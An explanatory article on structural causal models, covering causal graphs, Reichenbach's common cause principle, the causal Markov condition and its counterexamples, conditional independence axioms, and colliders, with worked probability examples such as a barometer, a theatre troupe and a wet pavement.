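# Structural Causal Models: Telling Causes from Correlations, Predicting Interventions and Analysing the Incentives of AI Systems

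## What is a structural causal model?

A structural causal model describes a system mathematically, with an equation for each quantity. The equation calculates the quantity's value from its direct causes and a term that stands for chance. The model also includes a graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Researchers in epidemiology, economics, biology, computer science and philosophy use these models to work out what data a supposed set of causes would produce, and which sets of causes could have produced the data they have. They also use them to predict what happens when somebody intervenes to change part of a system, which ordinary statistics alone cannot do. In *Causal inference in statistics*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) points out that nothing in the joint statistics of symptoms and diseases shows whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease.

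When air pressure drops, a barometer falls and a storm often follows. Someone who recorded only barometer readings and the weather would find that a falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, even though the barometer does not affect the weather. Air pressure is a common cause of both. The link between barometer and storm is a spurious association, which is a dependence that comes from a common cause rather than from one thing influencing the other.

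### Probability and independence

A variable is anything that can take different values. It may have many possible values, like a person's income, or just two that show whether something happened. The barometer model has three two-valued variables, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no: A (the air pressure falls), B (the barometer falls) and S (a storm comes). Suppose that the pressure falls on any given day with probability 0.2, and that the barometer falls with probability 0.9 if the pressure does and 0.1 if it does not. The same two probabilities hold for the storm. These numbers are illustrative, and a real barometer is wrong far less often.

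The joint probability of several values is the probability that they all occur together, and the full list of joint probabilities is the joint distribution. If the barometer's errors have nothing to do with the vagaries of the weather, each entry comes from multiplying three numbers:

| Pressure falls (A) | Barometer falls (B) | Storm (S) | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162 |
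| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.018 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.072 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648 |

The probabilities in the four rows with a storm add up to 0.26, so a storm occurs on about a quarter of days. Adding the rows where the barometer falls shows that the probability of a fall is also 0.26.

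The conditional probability P(X | Y) is the probability of X among only those cases in which Y holds. It equals the probability of X and Y together divided by the probability of Y. The probability that the barometer falls and a storm occurs is 0.162 + 0.008 = 0.17, so P(S=1 | B=1) = 0.17 / 0.26, or about 0.65. When the barometer stays up, the probability of a storm is only about 0.12. The 0.65 is lower than the 0.9 probability of a storm when the pressure has fallen, because the barometer is an imperfect guide to the pressure. After the barometer falls, the probability that the pressure has really fallen is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. The remaining 0.31 is the probability of a false alarm, in which case storms are rare.

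Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities for the other. Their joint probabilities are then the products of their separate probabilities. Barometer and storm are not independent, since 0.26 × 0.26 is about 0.07 and they occur together with probability 0.17. However, on days when the pressure falls, a storm has probability 0.9 whether the barometer falls (0.162 / 0.18) or not (0.018 / 0.020). On days of steady pressure, the probability is 0.1 in both cases. Someone who already knows the pressure therefore learns nothing more about storms from the barometer. Barometer and storm are conditionally independent given the pressure or, in the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's phrase, the pressure screens off one from the other.

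### The equations and the graph

So far there is only a table of probabilities. To turn it into a structural causal model, write down how each variable gets its value:

- A = U_A
- B = A if U_B = 0, and 1 − A if U_B = 1
- S = A if U_S = 0, and 1 − A if U_S = 1

The three U terms are disturbances, or influences that the model does not explain; the literature also calls them exogenous variables or errors. U_B covers whatever can make the barometer give a wrong reading, such as a sticking needle. U_S covers the humidity, the winds and everything else that determines whether a storm follows. U_A equals 1 with probability 0.2, U_B and U_S each equal 1 with probability 0.1, and the three are independent. On a day when U_A = 1, U_B = 0 and U_S = 1, the pressure falls, the barometer falls too, and no storm comes. Such a day, shown in the second row of the table, has probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 =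 0.018.

The general definition has the same ingredients. A structural causal model consists of

- a set of variables V₁, …, Vₙ;
- a disturbance Uᵢ for each variable;
- a function fᵢ for each variable, so that Vᵢ = fᵢ(the direct causes of Vᵢ, Uᵢ);
- a probability distribution over the disturbances.

The disturbances are the only source of randomness in the model. Once they have values, the equations determine the other variables one after another. The functions can take any form, and Pearl's treatment does not require knowing them. If the disturbances are independent and no variable causes itself, directly or through other variables, the joint distribution is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. For the barometer, this is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(S | A), the product used to fill in the table.

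A causal graph has an arrow from X to Y whenever X appears in the equation for Y. For the barometer it is B ← A → S. That is too small to show off the vocabulary, so take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a gas grill with three equations:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Here the knob, the gas level and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the meat runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done), and the other variables are yes or no. The parents of a variable are its direct causes, so Flame has the parents Gas level and Igniter. Its ancestors are all the variables that lead to it when you follow the arrows forwards, which adds Gas connected and Gas knob. Following the arrows forwards from Gas knob leads to its descendants, which are Gas level, Flame and Meat cooked. A path is a series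 of connected arrows, pointing in either direction, that visits no variable twice, such as Gas knob → Gas level ← Gas connected. In a directed path, all the arrows point the same way. The graphs here are acyclic, meaning that no directed path leads from a variable back to itself.

A graph contains less information than the equations it represents. If Flame were the sum of Gas level and Igniter instead of their product, the arrows would stay the same, but pressing the igniter would produce a flame even with no gas. Whether a cause is direct also depends on which variables the model includes. If Gas level were left out, the knob would become a parent of Flame.

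A missing arrow in a causal graph is a stronger claim than an arrow. An arrow from X to Y means that X may influence Y, perhaps only weakly, whereas a missing arrow, as Pearl stresses, means that the influence is zero. In the barometer example, the association between B and S is called spurious only because the graph has no arrow from B to S. Treating the disturbances as independent is also a claim of absence, in this case that the variables share no causes omitted from the graph. If damp air both jammed barometers and contributed to storms, U_B and U_S would be dependent, and the modeller would have to add humidity as a fourth variable or mark the hidden common cause with a double-headed arrow between B and S.

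### Why the equations have a direction

A structural equation works much like an assignment in a computer program, which computes the right-hand side and gives the result to the variable on the left. Pearl gives the example of a disease of severity x and a symptom of severity y, with y = βx + u, where β measures the strength of the disease's effect and u covers everything else that affects the symptom. Algebra lets us rearrange this as x = (y − u)/β, but reading that as a structural equation would mean that the symptom causes the disease. A structural equation also implies that changing a variable on the right can change the one on the left, but not the reverse. For example, turning up the gas raises the flame, but raising the flame by other means, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia's kerosene and a match, doesn't change the gas level.

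At first sight, it seems possible to tell the direction of causation from the data. Let Y = X + U, where the cause X and the disturbance U are independent and each has variance 1 (variance is a measure of spread). Rearranging gives X = Y − U. The philosopher Richard Scheines notes in *Causation* that the disturbance in this new equation is not independent of Y, because Y includes U. That dependence seems to indicate that the equation has the wrong causal direction.

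But there are other ways to reverse an equation besides rearranging it. In *Causality in Economics and Econometrics*, the economist Kevin Hoover (2006) gives a general recipe for a reversed system that passes the same test. With the numbers above, it yields X = ½Y + W, where W = ½X − ½U. The two parts of W, ½X and −½U, have opposite correlations with Y that cancel, so W is uncorrelated with Y. If X and U follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), W is also independent of Y. The two systems then have the same joint distribution and fit any set of data equally well, which econometricians call observational equivalence. The data cannot reveal that U stands for real influences on Y while W is a remainder from a calculation.

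The same problem arises with the barometer. Suppose the barometer drove the pressure and the pressure drove the storm (B → A → S). The barometer falls with probability 0.26, the pressure falls with probability 0.69 if the barometer has fallen and 0.03 if it has not, and the storm depends on the pressure as before. The first row of the table becomes 0.26 × 0.69 × 0.9, which is again 0.162 if the probabilities are not rounded first, and the other seven rows are also unchanged. People reject this model because of what they know about barometers, and a million more days of records would not give them evidence against it. The table does rule out some arrangements, such as one in which the barometer and the storm are unrelated causes of the pressure, because they would then be independent, and in the table they are not.

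### Where the models came from

The American geneticist Sewall Wright drew the first such graphs. In a 1921 paper, Wright complained that the correlation coefficient gives "merely the resultant of all connecting paths of influence". Shipley (2016) reprints the paper's opening in *Sewall Wright, path analysis and d-separation*. Wright wanted to measure each path separately, and had already done so in 1920 for the coat patterns of guinea pigs. Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, reconstructs the method. Wright drew arrows from heredity, shared environment and irregularities of development to the coat of each animal, basing them on biology rather than on the correlations, and gave each arrow a coefficient for its strength. Wright used two rules to turn the diagram into equations. The squared coefficients of the independent causes of one effect add up to 1, and the correlation between two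 variables is the sum, over the paths that connect them, of the products of the coefficients along each path. Wright took some of the numbers from correlations between relatives and others from Mendel's laws of inheritance, then solved for the rest. In a randomly mating group, heredity accounted for 42.2% of the variation and developmental irregularity for 57.5%, which left almost nothing for the shared environment. Statisticians mostly ignored the method for decades. Dong attributes this partly to the strangeness of the diagrams and partly to the hostility of Karl Pearson, the leading statistician of the day, to the idea of causation.

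In 1954 the social scientist Herbert Simon asked how to tell a spurious correlation from one that reflects a causal influence. His test, as Denis and Legerski (2006) describe it in *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis*, was to introduce a third variable and see whether the correlation between the first two persists or disappears. The correlation between barometer readings and storms disappears when pressure is held fixed, as the test requires of a spurious correlation. But it would also disappear if the barometer drove the pressure and the pressure drove the storm, in which case the barometer would be a real cause of storms. Simon therefore had to assume the direction of the arrows in advance, and also that the disturbances were uncorrelated. Denis and Legerski consider the second assumption so unlikely to hold in practice that most uses of path analysis should not be called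 causal modelling. Pearl starts from a similar premise, that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test, but he concludes that researchers should put their assumptions into the graph, where others can see and dispute them.

Sociologists, among them Hubert Blalock and Otis Dudley Duncan, revived path diagrams in the 1960s. The modern theory dates from the 1980s, when Pearl, then working on how machines might reason under uncertainty, developed a general account of the independences that a graph of arrows implies. Three philosophers at Carnegie Mellon, Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Scheines, recognised that Wright's path analysis was a special case of Pearl's account. Philosophers had spent some fifteen years trying to define causation in terms of something else, such as probability, and according to Scheines every attempt had failed. The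 three stopped looking for a definition. They started from direct causation and stated axioms connecting it with dependence and independence.

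## Why should a correlation have a causal explanation?

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines built their axioms on an idea from Hans Reichenbach. In *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956, Reichenbach imagined two lamps in a room going out at the same moment. Two bulbs are unlikely to burn out together by chance, so people look for a blown fuse. Hofer-Szabó quotes Reichenbach's general rule in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause".

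The precise version is about correlations rather than single coincidences. Suppose that two events A and B occur together more often than independent events would, so that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, either A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. In the last case C meets four conditions, here in the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020):

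1. P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
2. P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
3. P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
4. P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The first two conditions mean that knowing whether C occurred screens off A from B. The last two mean that C makes both A and B more likely.

### The theatre troupe

Reichenbach's own example is a small travelling theatre company. Now and then the leading lady falls ill and an understudy takes her place, and the same happens to the leading man. Both events are rare, but they tend to fall on the same evenings, because the two actors eat at the same restaurants and sometimes share tainted food. Suppose that the food is tainted with probability 0.1, and that each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.1 if it is not. Then

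- P(leading lady ill) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17, and the same for the leading man;
- P(both ill) = 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.073.

If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill with probability 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.0289. The company needs both understudies about two and a half times as often as that.

The four conditions always produce a correlation, whatever the numbers. Write c for P(C), a₁ and a₀ for the probability of A with and without C, and b₁ and b₀ for the same probabilities of B. Conditions 1 and 2 give P(A and B) = c·a₁b₁ + (1 − c)·a₀b₀. Subtract P(A) × P(B), multiply everything out, and what remains is

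P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = c(1 − c)(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀).

Conditions 3 and 4 make the last two factors positive. For the troupe, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0441, which equals 0.073 − 0.0289. For the correlation to be positive, c must also lie strictly between 0 and 1, so a cause that is always present cannot explain a correlation. If every restaurant served tainted food every night, both actors would be ill more often, but their illnesses would be independent.

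If both actors are ill one evening, the food is probably to blame. Evenings with tainted food account for 0.064 of the 0.073 probability that both are ill, so the probability that the food was tainted is about 0.88. But about one double illness in eight is a coincidence. If tainted food were ten times rarer, the illnesses would still be correlated, but the food would be to blame for only about 39% of the double illnesses. The principle therefore supports the conclusion that some type of event tends to make both actors ill, but does not establish what happened on a particular evening. Reichenbach was not always clear about this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* notes, and the story of the lamps makes it easy to confuse the two.

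The principle also does not apply to mere resemblance. British fish and chips and Japanese tempura both descend from a dish of the medieval Moors, but their resemblance involves no probabilities. Linguists do find a correlation when they go through word lists and see that English words beginning with *f* tend to have Spanish counterparts beginning with *p* (*fish* and *pez*, *father* and *padre*). The common cause is a consonant in the ancestral language. The sounds need not be similar, since the regular correspondence between Latin *du-* and Armenian *erk-* is equally good evidence of common descent.

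### The causal Markov condition

Reichenbach's four conditions suit a single cause that is either present or absent. Suppose the actors also travel on the same draughty trains, which give them both colds. Their illnesses are then correlated even on evenings when the food is good. Tainted food is still a common cause, but only the food and the trains together screen off one illness from the other. Conversely, an event can meet all four conditions without being a common cause. The leading lady's infection from the food screens off her illness from the leading man's, and he is more likely to be ill when she has the infection, but her infection does not make him ill.

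The causal Markov condition deals with such cases by referring to the whole causal graph. It requires each variable to be independent of its non-effects once its direct causes are known. In the gas grill, anyone who knows the gas level and whether somebody pressed the igniter learns nothing more about the flame from the knob's position. The condition excludes effects because they can carry further information. If the flame sometimes fails to catch, well-done meat is evidence that it caught this time. For a graph without cycles, the condition is equivalent to the product rule used for the barometer.

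Reichenbach's principle follows from the causal Markov condition, which implies that two dependent variables are connected by a path on which no two arrows meet head to head. (The full rule, d-separation, also covers what happens when other variables are known.) If neither variable causes the other, the path from one to the other first runs backwards along the arrows and then forwards, and the variable where it turns is a common cause of both. All the common causes together screen off the two variables from each other. The condition also covers intermediate causes, as when the gas level screens off the knob from the flame.

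The causal Markov condition holds only if the graph leaves out no common cause of the variables in it. A graph with just the barometer and the storm, and no arrow between them, would wrongly imply that they are independent. The condition also implies only independences, so we need a further assumption, faithfulness, to conclude that connected variables are dependent.

### Why believe it?

For Pearl, the condition is a theorem about structural causal models, which he and Thomas Verma proved in 1991. If we replace the direct causes in each variable's equation with their own equations, and repeat this until only disturbances are left, the disturbance U_X of a variable X appears only in the formulas for X and its effects. If the disturbances are independent, U_X is therefore independent of all the non-effects of X, including its direct causes. Once the direct causes are fixed, only U_X can still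 vary in the equation for X. The non-effects carry no information about U_X, so they carry no further information about X. In the barometer model, once the pressure is known, the only uncertainty about the storm comes from U_S. The barometer reading depends only on U_A and U_B, so it adds no information about the storm.

The theorem is not in dispute, but it assumes that the disturbances are independent. The natural justification is that the graph includes all the common causes, so the disturbances have no causal connection with one another. Inferring independence from this lack of connection requires Reichenbach's principle again, this time for the disturbances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls it inaccurate to say that the Markov condition justifies the principle. The proof does show that we need no further assumptions about the variables themselves, whatever the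 form of the equations.

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines treat the condition as an assumption about the world, one that experience supports and that experimenters already make. In a randomised trial of a drug for high blood pressure, a coin flip determines who takes the drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that education and health insurance, which normally influence who takes it, then no longer do. If the two groups end up with clearly different blood pressure, the experimenters conclude that the drug works. Strictly speaking, they have found a correlation between coin flips and blood pressure. They reason that blood pressure cannot affect an earlier coin flip and that nothing affects both, so the coin flip must affect blood pressure through the drug. Anyone who accepted correlations without any causal explanation could not draw this conclusion, so rejecting the condition altogether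 would mean giving up such inferences. The argument does not show that the condition holds without exception, since trials need it only for randomised treatments and their outcomes.

A third defence of the condition, given by Hausman and Woodward in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), is that anyone who gives it up must also give up the view that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Suppose that X and Y remain correlated when all the direct causes of X are held fixed, and that X does not cause Y. The remaining variation in X comes from its disturbance, which acts on X much as an experimenter would from outside. Y would then change whenever the disturbance changed X, so on the manipulation view X would cause Y, which contradicts the supposition. In *From metaphysics to method* (2006), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that the argument relies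 on a different premise, that any relation which passes a certain test is causal, and that the proof is invalid in any case. The dispute is about whether two things can vary together, by chance, without one influencing the other, as they do in the machine that is Cartwright's best-known counterexample.

### The chemical factory

A factory makes a chemical by a process that works, purely by chance, in 80% of runs. The process also produces a pollutant whenever it produces the chemical, and never otherwise. The process is the only common cause, and neither substance causes the other. Given that the process is running, both substances appear with probability 0.8, whereas the Markov condition requires 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

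Clark Glymour asked where this factory is, and answered "nowhere". His reply meets the objection if the principle is a generalisation about the actual world, as Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines hold, because a critic then has to produce a real case. If the principle were true because of what "cause" means, a factory we can coherently imagine would be enough to refute it.

Another reply is that the model lacks a variable. Gebharter and Retzlaff (2018), in *A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation*, trace this reply to Hausman and Woodward, among others. Something must happen between the start of the process and the two storage tanks, such as a reaction that either takes place or does not. Once we know whether it took place, we can learn nothing more about one tank from the contents of the other. This is convincing for any factory that engineers are likely to build. But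 Cartwright stipulates that there is no intermediate step, which is why such a factory is hard to find.

Physics has better candidates for a counterexample. An unstable particle decays by chance into two fragments that fly off in opposite directions. If a detector on the left finds a fragment, there is almost certainly another on the right, but nobody could have predicted their directions from anything about the particle beforehand. Schurz (2017), in *Interactive Causes*, considers such decays the major counterexample to screening off, and revises the Markov condition to allow for them. Gebharter and Retzlaff keep the condition unchanged and add a new, non-causal link between the fragments to the graph, because a background rule fixes how the parts of a whole are distributed once it divides. They treat the factory and a stone that breaks in two on a mountain top in the same way.

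The stone is less troubling than the particle. If a 2 kg stone breaks and one piece weighs 1.2 kg, the other must weigh 0.8 kg. An earlier event screens off one weight from the other only if it determines where the stone breaks. In classical physics, the exact state of the stone and of everything acting on it does determine this. Only quantum mechanics, and only on some interpretations, combines real chance with quantities that must add up to a fixed total.

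### Overlapping and coarse variables

The two weights are also hardly separate facts once the total is given, since either one then fixes the other. A dart that lands at random on a board is a plainer example. Let B be the event that it lands in the left half, and A the event that it lands in a region inside that half which covers a fifth of the board. A and B occur together with probability 0.2, while the product of their probabilities is 0.1. No cause screens off one from the other unless it determines where the dart lands, but the correlation needs no causal explanation, because any dart inside the smaller region is also inside the larger one.

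The usual remedy is to restrict the principle to distinct events, as the philosopher David Lewis did for causation in general. For example, typing the letters L-e-w is part of typing "Lewis" and does not cause it. The restriction handles the clear cases, but distinctness is hard to define. Two regions that overlap almost completely also seem insufficiently distinct, even if neither contains the other. But we can draw any two correlated events as overlapping regions in a diagram of possible outcomes, so a definition that excluded all overlap would exclude every correlation the principle is meant to explain. In practice, researchers rely on what their variables mean, and would not enter a person's income in pounds and in pence as two variables.

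Variables can also be too coarse. Suppose that half of the tainted meals are mildly tainted and make each actor ill independently with probability 0.6, while the other half are severely tainted and always make both ill. Each actor still falls ill after 80% of tainted meals. But both fall ill with probability (0.36 + 1) / 2 = 0.68, rather than the 0.64 we would expect if the illnesses were independent given tainted food, because one actor's illness makes it more likely that the meal was severely tainted. A record that distinguishes only tainted from untainted food therefore fails to screen off the illnesses from each other, although the real cause, the degree of contamination, does screen them off. The principle still holds in this case, but adjusting for a crude measure of a common cause leaves part of the spurious association in place.

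### Rising seas and bread prices

Elliott Sober (2001), in *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices*, presents a counterexample with nothing exotic about it. Both quantities have risen steadily for local reasons that have nothing to do with each other. San Pedro, in a reassessment also titled *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reprints Sober's invented figures:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
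|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level in Venice | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Bread price in Britain | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

The average sea level is 26.5 and the average price is about 11.6. Both are above average in the same half of the years, so they are above average together with frequency 1/2, whereas independence would give 1/4. More years of data would not remove the correlation, and a common cause is implausible given everything else we know.

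Kevin Hoover replies that the table shows an association in a sample, which is different from a correlation in the underlying probabilities. Frequencies are a good guide to probabilities when each observation is like a fresh draw from the same urn. Each year's sea level is close to the last, and the averages themselves drift over time, so these observations are not fresh draws. On this view, Reichenbach's principle does not apply to the table. But many other cases would then fall outside the principle too. An actor who is ill tonight will probably be ill tomorrow, so the theatre troupe's evenings are not fresh draws either.

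Daniel Steel accepts that the correlation is real and attributes it to mixing the two halves of the period. Both quantities are below average in each of the first four years and above average in each of the last four. Within either half, knowing one quantity tells us nothing about whether the other is above average. Steel concludes that the example refutes the principle as Reichenbach stated it, but that one should not apply the principle to trending data. San Pedro doubts that the example refutes it, because Reichenbach wanted to explain improbable coincidences, and it is not improbable that two rising quantities are both high late in the period.

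Hoover and Steel disagree about whether to call the association a correlation, but both advise researchers not to treat a shared trend as evidence of a causal connection, and to deal with the trends before using the principle.

### Entangled particles

Physicists have found a case in which careful choice of variables does not help. A source emits two photons in opposite directions, each towards a polarising filter with a detector behind it. A bulb on the detector lights up if the photon passes the filter and stays dark if the filter absorbs it. Physicists can prepare the pair in an "entangled" state in which the two bulbs always agree when the filters are at the same angle. The quantum state gives each bulb an even chance of lighting, so it does not screen off one bulb from the other, because they still always agree once the state is known.

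In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that no further property shared by the photons could both screen off the bulbs and reproduce all the predictions of quantum theory. A simple version of the argument uses three filter angles, 60 degrees apart. Since the bulbs never disagree at equal angles, a common cause that makes them independent must fix, for each pair of photons, whether the bulbs will be light or dark at each of the three angles. If it left anything to chance, the bulbs would sometimes disagree. With three angles and two possible outcomes, at least two of the angles must have the same outcome. If the experimenters choose two different angles at random, the bulbs should therefore agree at least a third of the time, but quantum theory predicts that they agree only a quarter of the time. In the early 1980s Alain Aspect's experiments showed that Bell's limits are violated, as quantum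 theory predicts.

The argument has two further premises. The first, locality, is that the angle of one filter does not affect the bulb on the other side, which is too far away for a signal to arrive in time, even at the speed of light. The second is that the common cause does not also influence which angles the experimenters choose. A defender of Reichenbach's principle can reject either premise. Because both concern a hidden cause, experiments cannot test them directly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the photons are not strictly empirical evidence against the principle. But the defender must then accept either influences faster than light or a hidden coordination between photons and experimenters, and most people would find an exception to the principle easier to believe.

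The exception hardly matters for epidemiology or economics. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, notes that entanglement appears only under very carefully controlled conditions. Ordinarily the particles interact with their surroundings long before anyone could measure such a correlation, and large-scale events behave as if the Markov condition held.

### The restricted principle

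Papineau proposes to limit the principle to quantities that deterministic equations produce from independent disturbances, since the proof of the Markov condition covers these. This excludes the photons, because nothing determines the outcomes. It also excludes bread prices, because the equation that produces them links each year's price to the previous year's rather than to other features of the same year. Selected samples are excluded too. If both anxiety and excess weight raise blood pressure, and a study admits only people with a certain blood pressure, the anxious participants will tend to weigh less, although neither trait influences the other. The equations still hold for these people, but the selection has made the disturbances dependent.

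A researcher cannot tell from a table of probabilities alone whether the principle applies to it. They also have to know, or assume, how the sample came about, whether the variables are distinct and fine-grained enough, and whether trends are involved. Some of this is already causal knowledge.

A table of correlations alone cannot refute the principle either. Hofer-Szabó and two colleagues proved that, for any finite set of correlations, one can always enlarge the probability model to include events that meet Reichenbach's four conditions. San Pedro finds such an event for Sober's figures, which is that a year falls in the second half of the period. This event screens off sea levels from bread prices perfectly, but San Pedro admits to not understanding how it could be a cause. Because the four conditions are so easy to satisfy, satisfying them does not establish that a hidden common cause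 exists. When two lamps go out, a fuse that someone can take out and examine is better evidence of a common cause.

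## How does a graph show which variables are independent?

The causal Markov condition gives one independence for each variable in a causal graph, and others follow from these. In the gas grill, someone who knows the gas level learns nothing more about the meat from the knob's position, even though the gas level is not a direct cause of cooked meat. We can derive these further independences with a few rules of inference or read them straight from the graph.

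### Rules for irrelevance

Dawid (1979), in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory*, used a handful of simple properties of conditional independence as a framework for much of statistics. Pearl and Azaria Paz later arrived independently at much the same properties, as axioms for when one piece of information is irrelevant to another. Write X ⊥ Y | Z for "X and Y are independent given Z", where each letter can stand for several variables. The axioms are:

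- Symmetry: if X ⊥ Y | Z, then Y ⊥ X | Z. If Y is irrelevant to X, then X is irrelevant to Y.
- Decomposition: if X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z, then X ⊥ Y | Z. If two facts together are irrelevant to X, each is irrelevant by itself.
- Weak union: if X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z, then X ⊥ Y | (Z, W). If two facts together are irrelevant to X, one of them stays irrelevant after we learn the other.
- Contraction: if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | (Z, Y), then X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z. If Y is irrelevant to X, and W is irrelevant once we have learned Y, then the two together were irrelevant from the start.
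- Intersection: if X ⊥ Y | (Z, W) and X ⊥ W | (Z, Y), then X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z. If Y is irrelevant once we know W, and W is irrelevant once we know Y, then even the two together are irrelevant.

Symmetry, decomposition, weak union and contraction hold in every probability distribution, and the proofs are short. For contraction, the second premise gives P(x | y, w, z) = P(x | y, z), and the first gives P(x | y, z) = P(x | z). Intersection is guaranteed only if every combination of values has a positive probability. Suppose that X is a person's tax bill, Y their income in pounds and W the same income in pence. Once one income figure is known, the other adds no information about the bill, but the two together are relevant to it. Intersection fails here because most combinations of Y and W are impossible.

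Pearl, in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, sums up weak union and contraction by saying that irrelevant information should not change what is relevant to what. This holds only when the facts are jointly irrelevant. For example, if a bell rings exactly when two fair coins match, neither the bell nor the second coin alone gives any information about the first coin, but together they determine it.

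The result about the grill needs only the first four axioms. Let K be the knob, L the gas level, F the flame and M the meat. The Markov condition supplies K ⊥ F | L and M ⊥ (K, L) | F. Then

1. M ⊥ K | (F, L), by weak union;
2. K ⊥ M | (F, L), by symmetry;
3. K ⊥ (F, M) | L, by contraction with K ⊥ F | L;
4. K ⊥ M | L, by decomposition.

No probabilities enter the derivation, so the result holds whatever the numbers are.

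### No finite list is complete

Pearl and Paz conjectured that the first four axioms were complete, meaning that they could derive every independence that follows from a given list of independences. The mathematician Milan Studený refuted the conjecture in 1989, and in 1992 proved that no finite list of such rules is complete. Studený (1994), in *Semigraphoids are Two-Antecedental Approximations of Stochastic Conditional Independence Models*, gives a rule that the four axioms cannot produce:

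If A ⊥ B | C, A ⊥ C | D and A ⊥ D | B, then A ⊥ C | B.

This can be shown by comparing how much information B, C and D each carry about A. The first premise means that B adds no information about A once C is known, so C carries at least as much as B. Likewise, D carries at least as much as C, and B at least as much as D, so all three carry the same amount. Since B and C together carry no more than C alone, they also carry no more than B alone, so C adds no information about A once B is known.

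The same argument works for a ring of any length, so no finite list of rules can derive every independence that follows from a set of premises. *Conditional Independence* (Nooitgedagt, 2008) gives a readable version of the proof. Suppose the longest rule on a list has m premises and a ring has more than m. Each rule can use at most m of the ring's premises, so it leaves out at least one. Studený constructed a distribution in which all the other premises hold and there are no further independences, apart from mirror images. A valid rule therefore cannot derive anything new from the premises it uses, although the full ring has further consequences.

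However, Studený also proved that the four axioms yield every valid rule with at most two premises. Sullivant (2007), in *Gaussian conditional independence relations have no finite complete characterization*, proved that no finite list of rules is complete for normally distributed variables either. More recently, the information theorist Cheuk Ting Li proved that no algorithm can decide, for every list of independences, whether another independence follows. An algorithm does exist if the number of values each variable can take is limited, as *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities* (2024) notes.

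Causal graphs avoid these difficulties because they start from a list with one independence statement for each variable. The variables are ordered so that causes come before their effects, and each variable is independent, given its parents, of all the other variables before it. The four axioms are enough to derive every independence that follows from such a list, and a simple test on the graph gives the same answers.

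### Chains, forks and colliders

Every path through a graph consists of three kinds of junction:

- In a chain, X → M → Y, the outer variables are normally dependent, and M screens off one from the other. The gas level does this for the knob and the flame.
- In a fork, X ← M → Y, the outer variables are also normally dependent, and M again screens them off, as air pressure does for the barometer and the storm.
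- In a collider, X → M ← Y, two arrows meet head to head. If nothing else connects X and Y, they are independent, but they normally become dependent once we know M.

Rain and a sprinkler can both wet a pavement. Suppose that on a spring night it rains with probability 0.3, the sprinkler runs with probability 0.4, and the two are independent. The pavement is wet in the morning if it rained, the sprinkler ran, or both.

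| Rain | Sprinkler | Pavement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | wet | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| yes | no | wet | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| no | yes | wet | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| no | no | dry | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |

The pavement is wet with probability 0.58, so someone who sees that it is wet should raise the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.30 / 0.58, or about 0.52. If they then learn that the sprinkler ran, the probability drops back to 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3, because the sprinkler accounts for the water. If they learn instead that it did not run, rain is certain. Rain and the sprinkler are therefore independent at first but become strongly dependent once someone sees that the pavement is wet. Computer scientists call this explaining away.

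Indirect evidence of the common effect has a similar result. Suppose a wet pavement is slippery with probability 0.8 and a dry one with probability 0.1. Someone who finds the pavement slippery should put the probability of rain at about 0.47. This falls to 0.3 if they learn that the sprinkler ran, and rises to about 0.77 if they learn that it did not. The rise is smaller than before because a dry pavement can also be slippery.

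Rain and the sprinkler are independent given that the pavement is dry, because a dry pavement rules out both. But conditional independence has to hold for every value of the known variable, and it fails when the pavement is wet. The dependence can also be positive. In the two-coin example, if the bell rings, heads on one coin means heads on the other.

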